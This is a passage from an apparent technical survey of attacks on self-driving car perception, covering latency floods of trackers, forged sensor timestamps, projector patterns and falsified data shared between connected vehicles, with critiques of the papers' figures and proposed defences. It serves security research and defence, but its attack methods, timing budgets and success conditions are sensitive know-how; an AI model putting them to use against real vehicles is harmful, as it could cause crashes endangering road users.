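Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zimmer and colleagues connected their cameras to a vehicle's brakes. The phantom tests are stronger evidence in this respect, because the Tesla's own software made the car slow down or stop. But those tests used hardware from 2020 or earlier, and the results may not apply to current software.

Tesla's later change to camera-only sensing could make these attacks easier or harder. A camera-only car has no radar to check whether a projected pedestrian is real, but the older Model X had radar and braked anyway. Software that compares successive images could in principle detect that a projected figure is flat, but it would need enough frames before the car has to brake.

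The 2025 tests of DiffSign on production cars used patterns that stayed in place, so they don't show how long a false sign must last to fool a newer car. Cameras also pick up brief or flashing light when there is no attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) covers how to protect driver-assistance systems against the lights of emergency vehicles, which a car has to handle correctly in ordinary traffic.

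## Slowing down or misaligning the vehicle's perception

An attacker can also leave the real objects in view but delay the software's response to them, so the car acts on an outdated scene. Researchers have done this by flooding the software with false objects, which take time to process, and by shifting one sensor's data in time.

### How false boxes slow the tracker

A detector first proposes many more boxes than there are objects. A step called non-maximum suppression discards boxes with low confidence, compares the rest in pairs and keeps one from each group of strongly overlapping boxes. For N boxes, this takes up to N² comparisons, so early latency attacks created as many false boxes as possible. Detectors cap the number of boxes they pass on, which limited the effect of these attacks.

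Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, attacked the tracker instead. Because unmatched tracks survive for R frames, false objects from many frames can accumulate. SlowTrack makes false boxes appear in one region of the image after another. Each group starts new tracks and reappears just before the tracker would delete them. If the detector passes on at most n boxes per frame, the tracker can end up with Rn tracks, and matching them takes about

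n × Rn = Rn²

comparisons per frame. With a cap of 100 boxes and R = 30, that means 3,000 tracks and 300,000 comparisons. A street with 20 objects needs about 400.

The researchers altered recorded images digitally and assumed full knowledge of the detector. They measured the delay on three desktop graphics cards. On an RTX 2080 Ti, the detector YOLOv5 and the Kalman-filter tracker SORT took 1.082 seconds per frame under attack, about 50 times as long as normal. With three other trackers, the time on the same card ranged from 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. Ma and colleagues also tried a patch in a digital test, with similar results, but said it was unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

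The driving test ran Baidu Apollo in a simulator with modelled delays added. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and the other was at a junction with a stop sign. The vehicle crashed in 95% of 80 runs and never crashed without an attack, though the paper's introduction gives the crash rate as 70%.

The crash rates don't rise with the measured delays. An older attack slowed the tracker BoT-SORT to 3.2 seconds per frame and caused crashes in 50% of runs, while SlowTrack slowed ByteTrack to only 0.6 seconds per frame and caused crashes in 80% to 90%. A longer delay should not be safer, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how much delay a car can tolerate.

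### A projector in a car park

SlowTrack divides the image into regions and uses one at a time. This is a disadvantage in the physical world, where an attacker can alter only a few surfaces and would leave most of that small area unused. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the whole available surface in every frame and varies the shape of the false boxes. A box 40 pixels wide and 10 high, centred on one 10 wide and 40 high, has an overlap (IoU) of only 0.14 with it, so the tracker treats them as different objects and starts a track for each.

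The attack also keeps most of the false tracks out of the tracker's output. A car that detected hundreds of obstacles would probably stop, which would prevent the intended crash. The attack switches between shapes so that few tracks get enough consecutive detections to reach the planner, but the tracker still has to process every track.

The team projected the patterns onto surfaces in a car park and filmed two scenarios, a U-turn and a left turn, with a camera that moved like a vehicle driving, slowing and turning. They then ran the detector and tracker on the videos. The delay per frame was 0.8 to 1.1 seconds with OC-SORT, 1.3 to 1.7 with SORT and 3.7 to 5.7 with BoostTrack+, so the reported average of 2.5 seconds is much higher than the delay with OC-SORT. Tracking accounted for 99% of the delay.

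| | SlowTrack | SlowPerception |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false boxes | Digital changes to recorded images | Projected patterns filmed in a car park |
| Graphics cards | Titan V, RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3090 | Titan V, RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3090 |
| Time per frame under attack | 0.6 to 4.1 s | 0.8 to 5.7 s |
| Driving test | 80 simulated runs with modelled delays | 60 simulated runs with an added delay of about 0.9 s |
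| Crashes or missed stops | 95% | 97% |

When the team adapted SlowTrack to the projector, the attack produced an average delay of only 0.28 seconds. In the driving test, it caused missed stops in 20% of runs at 35 mph (56 km/h) and had no effect in the other settings.

The 97% comes from OC-SORT's delay, which is the shortest of the three and so makes the test harder for the attacker. Even so, the car missed the stop sign in every run at 25 mph (40 km/h). The 0.9-second delay alone does not easily explain this, because at that speed the car travels 10 m during the delay and brakes in another 10 m, so it could stop for a sign it first detected at 40 m.

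The lower frame rate may explain the difference. A tracker has to finish one frame before it can update its tracks with the next, so pipelining can't hide this delay as it hides delays spread across modules. At 0.9 seconds per frame, a tracker that needs four frames to confirm a new sign (H = 4) takes about 3.6 seconds, during which the car covers 40 m. Whether this happened in the simulation depends on how the team added the delay.

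### Caps, deadlines and car computers

Capping the number of boxes per frame does not stop either attack, because tracks accumulate over many frames. When Ma and colleagues varied this cap and several matching thresholds in digital tests, the delay never fell below 1.7 seconds.

They expect a cap on the number of tracks to work better but did not test one. A cap would limit computing time directly, but the tracker would need a rule for which tracks to keep. If it rejected new tracks once it was full, false objects could fill it and keep out a real pedestrian, turning the latency attack into a hiding attack. A tracker that prioritized established tracks and nearby objects would be harder to exploit this way.

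Neither study tested a fixed time budget, such as 100 ms per frame for a system running at 10 Hz. A tracker that stopped at this deadline would deliver an incomplete list of objects, or none, instead of a late one. This is safer only if the planner detects the missing data and slows the vehicle.

The measured delays show that the workload grows under attack, but a production car's processor could make the delays longer or shorter. The machine with the newest graphics card was usually not the fastest under attack, probably because much of the tracking runs on the general-purpose processor. A chip with powerful hardware for neural networks might therefore help little. But research trackers are rarely written for speed, and a manufacturer's version could probably handle 2,000 tracks much faster.

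Testing on recorded video also ignores how far the car travels while false tracks accumulate. If each processed frame adds 100 false tracks, and the time per frame rises evenly to one second at 2,000 tracks, a live tracker would need 20 frames, or about ten seconds, to reach that number. A car moving at 10 km/h covers 28 m in that time, while one at 60 km/h covers 167 m and may already have passed the projector. The car park was therefore a favourable setting for the attacker. Bright surroundings would also weaken the projection.

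The attacker also needs to know which detector the vehicle uses. Patterns made for YOLOv5 caused almost no delay on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Patterns made for several detectors slowed all of them by seconds, but a pattern made for YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 still had no effect on YOLOv3. The combined patterns worked only on the detectors used to make them, although Ma and colleagues describe this as successful transfer.

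### A detector that keeps writing

Pix2Seq is a detector that lists objects one symbol at a time, as a language model writes text, and stops when it produces an end symbol. An attack can keep the detector running by delaying that symbol, without creating thousands of tracks. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect on a car following another vehicle. The attacker places a sticker on the camera or a pattern at the roadside.

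The attack raised the detector's time per image from about 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, so in a 40-second drive it would process about 12 images instead of 400. The car collided in all 40 runs under attack and in none of the normal runs. In a separate scenario, the car drove through a red light because it was still acting on an earlier signal.

The simulated car compensated for delays with a prediction module that treated other vehicles' speeds as constant. Chen and colleagues note that such predictions usually extend only about two seconds ahead. When a vehicle brakes steadily, the error in its predicted position grows with the square of the delay. If a car ahead at 70 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² just after the camera takes an image, the prediction puts it 2.4 m too far ahead after 0.9 seconds and 31 m too far after 3.2 seconds.

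However, the car ahead was stationary in the run that Chen and colleagues describe in detail. A stationary car is still where it was three seconds earlier, so accurate time stamps and a record of the vehicle's own movement should have been enough to place it correctly. The attack also made the detector report false results, which may have contributed to the collisions. The 100% collision rate therefore doesn't isolate the effect of delay. Limiting the length of the detector's output would cap the delay, but it could cut off real objects at the end of the list.

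### Old scans with new time stamps

Cameras and LiDARs take measurements at different moments, so fusion has to decide which image belongs with which scan. It usually compares their time stamps and accepts a pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where t_C and t_L are the time stamps of the camera image and the LiDAR scan, and τ is the permitted difference. The check doesn't look at the data themselves. If a time stamp is wrong, fusion may combine a current image with an old scan.

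*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this process called DejaVu. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through a diagnostic port, a compromised software update or tampering during manufacture. They can then disturb the shared clock, falsify a sensor's time stamps or resend old data as new. They don't have to aim a lamp or laser at the moving car, but gaining access to the network is a serious obstacle.

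The researchers shifted recorded data by one to five frames. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. The table shows the scores for cars.

| Detector and dataset | No shift | Camera one frame late | LiDAR one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | 84.1 | Almost unchanged | 9.7 | About as low as with LiDAR alone |
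| BEVFusion, nuScenes | 88.8 | About 82 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

Both detectors depended mainly on LiDAR. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) had found a related weakness in fusion models, even without an attacker. Their accuracy fell in proportion to the share of frames that were stuck.

The detector may still have been detecting many of the cars despite the drop to 9.7, because KITTI usually counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps its true position by at least 70%. A KITTI frame lasts about 0.1 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m. For a parked car 4.5 m long, a box based on the old scan would overlap the true position by only 53%, even if its size was exactly right, so the car would count as missed. A 1.4 m error may matter little to a vehicle that is already braking for the car, but much more to one passing close beside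 it.

When both sensors were delayed, BEVFusion's score fell by 89% even though the camera and LiDAR still matched each other, so this result also shows the effect of old data rather than misalignment. nuScenes also has labels for only two frames a second, so a shift of one labelled frame would be half a second, five times as long as in KITTI.

Tracking depended more on the camera. For MMF-JDT, a combined detector and tracker tested on KITTI, a three-frame camera delay reduced tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. A constant five-frame delay in both sensors reduced it by only 1.4%, while random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%. Random delays put the frames out of order, which makes objects much harder to follow from one frame to the next.

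Shahriar and colleagues also tested the attack on a small automotive network that replayed KITTI data. Disturbing the shared clock made the fusion software accept mismatched pairs. It also briefly interrupted the sensor messages, which a monitoring system could detect.

In a closed-loop simulation with Autoware, the attacker replayed old LiDAR scans. In one case, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The simulated vehicle had three LiDARs and a camera for traffic lights, so these results probably show the danger of outdated LiDAR data rather than of mismatched camera and LiDAR data.

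The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a physical vehicle or include the irregular delays of a real network, and those delays would make the shift harder to control. Their recordings also had low frame rates. On a sensor that delivers twice as many frames a second, a one-frame shift is half as long, so an attacker would need to delay the data by more frames to cause the same error.

### Choosing when to delay

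A constant delay may not be the most effective. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) trained an attacking program, the Split Temporal Adversary, to choose which of a driving model's inputs to delay and when. It could replace either the camera image or the data on speed and planned route with data from ten simulation steps earlier. The tests ran in closed loop in the CARLA simulator.

The attacker could delay an input in up to 30 steps of each episode. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so this generous budget covered at least 60% of the drive. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision. PPO, SAC and DARRL are driving models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the fourth uses a vision-language model.

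| Driving model | No attack | Random delays to one input | Chosen delays (STA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language model | 2% | 0% | 62% |

Random delays had little effect even though they used almost the whole budget, so it matters which input is delayed and when. A delay that may change nothing on an empty road can cause a crash if it comes just before a bend or another car.

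Xiong and Chang also report that their attack on PPO used 17.8% fewer delayed steps than an attack that altered the inputs. Part of this difference may be due to their attack's higher collision rate, because an episode that ends early leaves fewer steps to attack. DARRL was more vulnerable to altered inputs, which caused collisions in 32.2% of episodes.

The attacker did not need to know the driving model's internals, but it had to observe the model's commands and practise against it for 800,000 steps. The tests included no LiDAR. The real length of the delay depends on the length of the simulator's step. Ten steps last one second at 0.1 seconds each, but half a second at 0.05 seconds each. The budget is also a rule of the experiment, and an attacker who controlled the vehicle's network might be able to delay every message.

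### Protecting and checking the clock

Shahriar and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures for time stamps and sequence numbers that only increase, which would expose many forged or repeated messages. But a signature proves only which unit wrote the time stamp, so a sensor could still sign the wrong time if it was compromised or its clock had been disturbed. The vehicle should also compare the network clock with satellite time and local hardware clocks.

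Another check is to compare data from different sensors. If the wheel and inertial sensors show that the car has moved 2 m but successive LiDAR scans show no movement, the scans are probably old. Shahriar and colleagues tested a related method that compares camera and LiDAR features over three successive messages and learns how they normally agree. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

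| Dataset | Constant delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| nuScenes | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The scores are good, but a car makes this check many times a second. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would cause six false alarms a minute. The researchers trained and tested the detector on different halves of the same dataset, so it might raise more false alarms on unfamiliar roads. Random delays are also harder to distinguish from normal variation in timing.

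Accurate time stamps would also help against SlowPerception, because the planner could calculate how old its information was and slow the vehicle. Setting the alarm threshold would still be difficult. On the vehicle that He and Shi measured, an attack that added 0.9 seconds to the average delay would bring it to about 1.4 seconds, roughly the longest delay they measured without an attack.

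## False data in shared perception between vehicles

A car's sensors can't see behind a lorry or around a corner, but another car nearby may have a clear view. In shared perception, also called cooperative or collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio, and each vehicle detects objects in the combined data. An attacker who controls one of these vehicles can send false data without needing a sticker, lamp or laser. The attacker can also travel alongside the victim and so keep up the attack for much longer than from the roadside. However, the attacker must finish computing the false data before the victim combines the next set of frames.

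Digital signatures don't prevent this attack, because the attacker's vehicle is a legitimate participant and signs the false data itself.

### Sharing points, features or boxes

In early sharing, vehicles send raw LiDAR points. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts one scan at about 4 MB. At ten scans a second, each vehicle would have to send 320 Mbit/s, far more than a typical 20 MHz radio channel can carry.

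In late sharing, vehicles send only the boxes around the objects they have detected. This takes little data but leaves out details that would help another vehicle recognise a partly hidden object.

Intermediate sharing is a compromise and the main subject of recent research. Each vehicle uses a neural network to convert its scan into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above. The receiving vehicle merges the maps and detects objects in the result.

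With late sharing, an attacker can send a false box. Attacking intermediate sharing takes much more work, because the attacker has to calculate which changes to the numbers will produce the desired error after merging.

### Data that arrive too late

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) made small changes to one vehicle's feature map. With two vehicles, one of them the attacker, the victim's detection score fell from 82 to 8 out of 100. With six vehicles, it fell only from 93 to 76, because the honest vehicles' data diluted the false data.

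To save time, Tu's team reused the changes from the previous frame, shifted them to account for the attacker's movement, and refined them with one calculation step. Without this reuse, one step per frame lowered the two-vehicle score only to 57.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, objected that the attack was still unrealistic because its calculation step uses the detector's output for the frame under attack. The attacker would therefore need all the vehicles' data from that frame. But the vehicles' LiDARs don't start their scans at the same moment, and the data take time to arrive. When the attacker has to send false data for frame n, the victim may not have finished its own scan, so the attacker can rely only on data from frame n − 1 and earlier.

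Zhang and colleagues also required that the false data look plausible and that the attacker be able to choose where the error appears. Tu's attack does not target a location. When Zhang's team reproduced it, the attack created an average of 56 false objects per frame, some of them off the road, and produced the intended error at a chosen location in only 14% to 22% of cases. The team had supplied the current-frame data the attack needs, so these low rates are due to the lack of targeting, not the timing problem.

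### One cycle of 100 milliseconds

Zhang and colleagues solved the timing problem by preparing the attack one frame ahead. The attacker calculates changes that would work on frame n − 1 and moves them to where the target should be in frame n. If the target's centre moves from cell (x₀, y₀) of the feature map to (x₁, y₁), the change at cell (a, b) moves to

(a − x₀ + x₁, b − y₀ + y₁).

In the example timeline, each message takes 5 ms and the attacker's scan ends 5 ms before the victim's. The timeline leaves out the time needed to turn a scan into a feature map.

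| Time | Victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Finishes scan n − 1, sends the data and starts scan n | Is already recording its own scan n |
| 5 ms | Continues scanning | Receives the victim's data and starts computing |
| 94 ms | Continues scanning | Finishes computing after 89 ms |
| 95 ms | Continues scanning | Finishes scan n, adds the prepared changes and sends the result |
| 100 ms | Finishes scan n, receives the false data and starts fusion | Starts preparing for the next frame |

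If a cycle lasts T and each message takes t, the attacker's computing time C must satisfy

C ≤ T − 2t.

Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 89 ms for intermediate sharing, on a vehicle computer with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A single optimisation step took 67 ms of this. For early sharing, the main calculation took 54 ms.

If the attack on intermediate sharing needs C = 89 ms for computing and must finish within T = 100 ms, each message can take at most 5.5 ms. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) gives typical delays of 20 to 100 ms. Even at 20 ms per message, the attack would miss its deadline because only 60 ms would remain for computing.

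The attacker could instead prepare two frames ahead, which leaves 160 ms. The attacker must then predict the target's movement further ahead, but the error is small compared with the 5 by 5 m area being changed. If the target brakes at 7 m/s² and the attacker assumes constant speed, the prediction is off by 14 cm after 0.2 seconds.

Limiting the calculation to one step reduces the attack's success much more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate by 63 percentage points for appearing attacks and 48 for hiding attacks. Inserting false LiDAR points into the scan first, so that the calculation started closer to the desired result, recovered 53 and 8 percentage points, respectively. Preparing the attack one frame ahead caused no noticeable further loss.

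### Simulated traffic and recorded drives

The team tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected vehicles. The target was always within 30 m of the victim.

| Type of sharing | False object appears | Real object disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Hiding an object almost never works with late sharing because the attacker can't delete a box sent by an honest vehicle. The success rates for false objects are somewhat inflated because any overlap between a detected box and the intended location counted as a success.

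For more realistic tests, the researchers recorded eight scenarios with three LiDAR-equipped cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. They added the attacks to the recordings and ran the altered data through Baidu Apollo's driving software. In one scenario, a false vehicle crossed the path of a car turning right. With early sharing, the false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass.

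In another scenario, the victim was pulling out of a parking space while a car approached from behind. The early-sharing attack hid that car in the first 45 frames and failed in the last five, which was too late to avoid the collision that Apollo reported. No real car braked or crashed because of an attack, but the tests show that the errors lasted long enough to change Apollo's decisions.

Lost messages weakened the attacks more than timing errors did. Delaying half of the LiDAR frames by 100 ms barely changed success rates, but dropping 10% of messages at random lowered them by 10% to 20%.

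### What the sender could have seen

With early sharing, false points must be consistent with the attacker's position. A LiDAR measures along fixed directions and records the first surface each beam hits, so a scan that shows points behind a solid wall would look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept each beam's direction and changed only the distance at which it appeared to hit something.

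Distant targets are harder to fake because an object four times as far away receives about a sixteenth as many beams, which leaves the attacker few points to change. In the parking scenario, the attack failed at the end because the approaching car had moved farther from the attacker. The attack also works less well when honest vehicles are close to the target and contribute many true points.

Feature maps limit the attacker less. Their numbers have no obvious geometric meaning, so the attacker mainly has to keep them within the normal range. For intermediate sharing, in which vehicles exchange feature maps, the team found no clear relation between the attack's success and how well each vehicle could see the target.

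### Comparing maps of free space

Honest vehicles can still detect that the result contradicts their own sensor data. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which each vehicle shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. CAD treats a detected car as suspicious if another vehicle's map marks that area as free. It also treats an occupied area as suspicious if no object was detected there. Each map is only about 10 KB, and the whole check takes 92 ms.

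CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%, according to the study's summary. In the detailed results, the detection rate ranges from 81% to 84% across the different attacks, with false-positive rates between 2.0% and 5.6%. The false-positive rate rose to about 14% for pedestrians, because they occupy an area similar in size to ordinary map errors.

The maps must also describe the same moment. A car 1.8 m wide travels 1.67 m in 100 ms at 60 km/h, so two maps without false data can differ over 3 m² if they were recorded 100 ms apart. CAD corrects for this using each object's estimated motion. When half of the frames were 100 ms late, it detected 60% of false objects and 40% of missing objects with this correction, compared with 35% and 15% without it. These figures include ordinary detector errors as well as attacks.

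In the recorded scenarios, CAD gave a warning at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. That is enough warning for a car to stop from 30 km/h, assuming the delay that He and Shi measured and braking at 7 m/s². From 60 km/h, the car would need about 1.7 seconds of warning.

### Faster attacks and smaller errors

Research since 2025 has reduced the computing time these attacks need. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, trained a neural network in advance to generate the false data. Their attack, HetPoison, takes about 2 ms per frame on an embedded computer, while a 500-step search takes 2.3 to 28.6 seconds. With 20 ms message delays, HetPoison would use a thirtieth of the available time.

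HetPoison also works with old data. When its information about the victim was one frame old, the victim's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.008 higher than with current data. With a five-frame delay, it was at most 0.016 higher. When the attacker used a step-by-step search instead, a one-frame delay raised the score by 0.03 to 0.11. The deadline is therefore a much weaker protection than it was in 2023, at least against an attacker who can train on a similar system.

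On recordings from real cars and roadside sensors, HetPoison hid 52% to 61% of the vehicles that two sharing methods would otherwise have detected. In simulation, it also hid 39% to 51% of the objects that only the victim's own LiDAR could see, because merging mixed the false features with the victim's correct ones. A vehicle that also ran its detector on its own data alone could still find these objects, though this takes extra computing. The study did not test whether a car would brake or crash.

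*CP-FREEZER* uses false feature maps to slow the victim's software. The maps create many false bounding boxes, which raised the processing time to between 1.0 and 4.1 seconds per frame on one graphics card. The attacker shifts the victim's previous feature map to the victim's current position. This shift corrects for only one cycle, but the attack has ten steps of 50 ms each, so it takes half a second, or five cycles, if it performs them all for one frame. The researchers ran the attack on a vehicle's computer with sensor data from a simulated dataset.

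Some defences make this delay worse. ROBOSAC runs the detector repeatedly to compare the results from different groups of vehicles and find one that disagrees. For one sharing method, this increased the processing time from 81 times to 778 times the normal level.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that uses smaller errors to avoid detection. The attack shifts the detected position of a real car by no more than 0.5 m per frame, and the victim's tracker and prediction module turn these shifts into a false lane change. CAD ignores contradictions smaller than about 2.7 m², and shifting a 4 m long car sideways by 0.5 m creates a contradiction of only 2 m².

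The attack needs less than 50 ms per frame and no current data from other vehicles. In closed-loop simulation, move-in attacks (as in tracker hijacking) caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios, and move-out attacks increased the risk of collision in 40%. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A new defence that examines individual objects near the vehicle's path detected 58% to 84%, with a false-positive rate of 5%. At ten checks a second, that rate could produce a false alarm every two seconds.

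An attacker can also place errors where the victim has no view of its own. The attack in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 40 to 56 ms per message without access to the victim's model, and avoided two existing defences in up to 100% of cases. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that errors in blind spots are usually too far away to be dangerous, and give an example in which the nearest was more than 20 m from the victim. At 60 km/h a car needs about 28.5 m to react and stop, so that distance does not guarantee safety, although an error several lanes away matters less.

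Lin and colleagues also propose a defence that checks whether objects move consistently over time and whether their sender has been reliable. It rejected more than 90% of such attacks. But a check over several frames takes time, and a short attack may end before it is detected. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), two older trust-based defences, LUCIA and MATE, did little better than chance against attacks lasting five or seven frames. With Apollo's tracker settings, four frames are enough to create a false object and six to drop a real one.

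### Road trials and the first connected cars

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described shared perception as moving towards deployment, with road trials in countries including Germany, France, the United States and Japan. The radio standard for communication between vehicles dates from 2017, but a car that can send short warnings may not share LiDAR data or feature maps. The attack studies from 2025 and 2026 tested attacks in simulations and on research recordings, not on vehicles in regular service.

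The first cars to share sensor data on ordinary roads would often have few others nearby to check a message. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim, but every scenario had at least three connected vehicles. If the victim had only its own map, CAD would detect about 70% of false objects but only 24% to 29% of missing ones. These figures again include ordinary detector errors. Tu's attack was also strongest with just two connected vehicles.

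## What a realistic threat model should state

A success rate applies only to the conditions in which researchers measured it. For each of the eight attacks, the table gives the greatest range and speed tested, and the last column gives the test that came closest to an attack on a car driving itself.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Range and speed tested | How long it must work | Timing knowledge | Deadline | Strongest test |
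|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that hides a stop sign | On the sign, in advance | 45 m filmed; 56 km/h simulated | Almost every frame of the approach | None | Where the car must brake | Simulated car with filmed detection rates; small model car |
| Altered sign read by a production car | On the sign, in advance | 50 m; 8 km/h | Hidden sign: whole approach. False sign: until the car stores it | None | Where the car passes the sign | Production cars' displays; two older Teslas sped up |
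| Screen that shifts a tracked car | On the back of a car | 70 km/h simulated | About four frames | Screen and camera frames must coincide | Before the false track expires or the real one returns | Screen filmed from a moving car, then simulation |
| Road patch or stickers | On the road, in advance | About 40 km/h (stickers); 45 km/h (replayed lines) | About 0.9 s for the full patch | None | Before the driver takes over | Tesla steering itself over stickers |
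| Laser that hides objects from LiDAR | Beside the lane, aimed | 110 m; 60 km/h | Almost every scan until the car must react | None, or roughly when the scan reaches the object | Where the car must react | Driverless vehicle at 5 km/h with an older sensor |
| Brief or flickering light | Projector, screen or lamp near the road | 32 m; 30 km/h | 0.4 s for a false sign; most frames for stripes | None for a false sign; row timing for stripes | While the car can still act on the sign | Tesla that braked for projected and displayed images |
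| Delayed perception | Projector near the road, or access to the car's network | 56 km/h simulated | Until false tracks pile up, or at chosen moments | When a delay would matter, if the attacker picks the moment | Before the car passes the projector or the hazard | Simulated drives |
| False data between vehicles | Another connected car | Target within 30 m | Four frames to add an object, six to remove one | When the victim combines data | The next exchange, usually within 100 ms | Recorded drives run through Apollo; simulation |

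### Constant and momentary success

The attacks differ most in how long they must last. A patch has to hide a stop sign for nearly the whole approach, while a false sign or a displaced tracking box can work in less than a second because the car's memory retains the error.

Researchers have changed the motion of full-size cars mainly by showing them something false. Teslas braked for a projected pedestrian, sped up after misreading a speed limit and followed stickers into the oncoming lane. The evidence for hiding attacks is weaker and comes from a driverless vehicle at 5 km/h and a small model car. Hiding attacks may be just as dangerous, but researchers can't safely test them at road speed because a hidden obstacle ends the test with a crash, while a false one usually just makes the car stop.

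The other main difference is between fixed objects and aimed devices. A patch or sticker needs no timing and nobody on site. Every passing car is exposed to it, so even an unreliable one has many chances to work. But its pattern stays the same for every speed, lane and camera, and it remains at the scene as evidence. Someone with a laser can target one vehicle and switch the laser off afterwards, but has to start in time and keep the beam on the sensor.

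### Eight entries and a worked example

Where an attack has to start depends on delays on both sides. Suppose the car's tracker already follows an object that the attacker wants to hide. The attack must cause R misses in a row before the car reaches the last point at which it could still react and stop. If the sensor delivers η frames a second, the car reacts after t seconds and the attacker needs δ seconds to find the sensor and aim, the attacker has to begin when the car's distance from the object is still

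D = v²/2a + v(t + R/η + δ).

D is 47 m for a car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s², with a latency of 0.52 seconds, ten LiDAR scans a second, R = 6 and an attacker's delay of half a second. With R = 40, D is 104 m. A laser 10 m behind the object would then have to reach a sensor 114 m away, slightly beyond the greatest range in the road tests.

A threat model that supports this kind of calculation needs eight entries. The table lists them for the timed laser attack that hid a pedestrian from a newer LiDAR.

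| Entry | What to state | Example: laser attack at 60 km/h | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing path | Where the attacker or object is, and from which angles the sensor can see it | Laser 2 m from the lane and 10 m beyond the pedestrian, on a straight, flat road | Road test |
| Speed range | The speeds at which the attack works | 10 to 60 km/h | Road test with a human driver |
| Time window | The distances and number of frames in which the attack must work | Six misses in a row, then no four detections in a row before the car is 28.5 m away | Calculation |
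| Synchronisation | What the attacker must know about the sensor's timing | Roughly when each scan reaches the pedestrian | Road test |
| Attacker's delay | Time to notice the vehicle, compute and aim | 0.5 s to start; the aim may then lag by up to 0.2 s | Assumption and calculation |
| Victim's memory | H and R, or spatial memorisation | H = 4, R = 6 | Apollo's settings |
| Vehicle-level outcome | What the vehicle does differently | It brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps into its lane | Untested at this speed |
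| Chance of intervention | Whether a driver, map or other sensor could prevent the outcome | Cameras, radar or an attentive driver could detect the pedestrian | Untested |

The limit of 0.2 seconds comes from the geometry. When the car is 28.5 m from the pedestrian, its sensor is 38.5 m from the laser and moves sideways across the line of aim at 1.5 m/s. A beam 60 cm wide, centred on the sensor, misses it after 0.2 seconds unless the aim is corrected.

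The distance at which the attack begins matters just as much. An attacker who begins when the car is 50 m from the pedestrian has about six scans before the car reaches 40 m, and in the road tests the attack always succeeded over that distance. The tracker then drops the pedestrian, and about seven scans remain in which the detector could find the person four times in a row. If the attack hides the pedestrian at the 87% rate measured between 40 and 30 m, the chance of four detections in a row is about 0.1%. An attacker who begins 0.7 seconds later, at 38.5 m, needs six successes in a row at the same rate and has a 43% chance of getting them. Both probabilities assume that the scans are independent.

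The outcome entry should also say how severe the effect is. If an attack makes a car start braking x metres too late, the car reaches the obstacle at a speed of

√(2ax),

as long as x is shorter than the braking distance. With hard braking at 7 m/s², a delay of 1 m leads to an impact at 13 km/h, and a delay of 5 m to one at 30 km/h. A bare collision rate counts both as the same result.

### Following an error from sensor to collision

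*SoK*, the 2025 survey, represents the path from an attack to its outcome as a graph. Each point is a physical attack, an error in one module or a physical consequence, and each arrow is labeled with the condition under which one leads to the next.

The researchers rate each point on several attributes. Continuity is low if an error lasts for a single frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it occurs in every frame. Distance is close if the error requires an immediate response, medium if it will affect the vehicle soon, and far if it has no direct influence. Two yes-or-no entries record whether the victim is moving and whether the error itself changes over time, such as a false car whose position changes.

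One graph in the survey shows two ways the same laser can cause hard braking. A false car directly ahead triggers braking at once, but creating one within about 5 m of a modern LiDAR is difficult. A moving false car farther away can also cause hard braking through the prediction module, but it must persist and move plausibly over many scans.

Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers each reviewed a graph of an attack they knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty.

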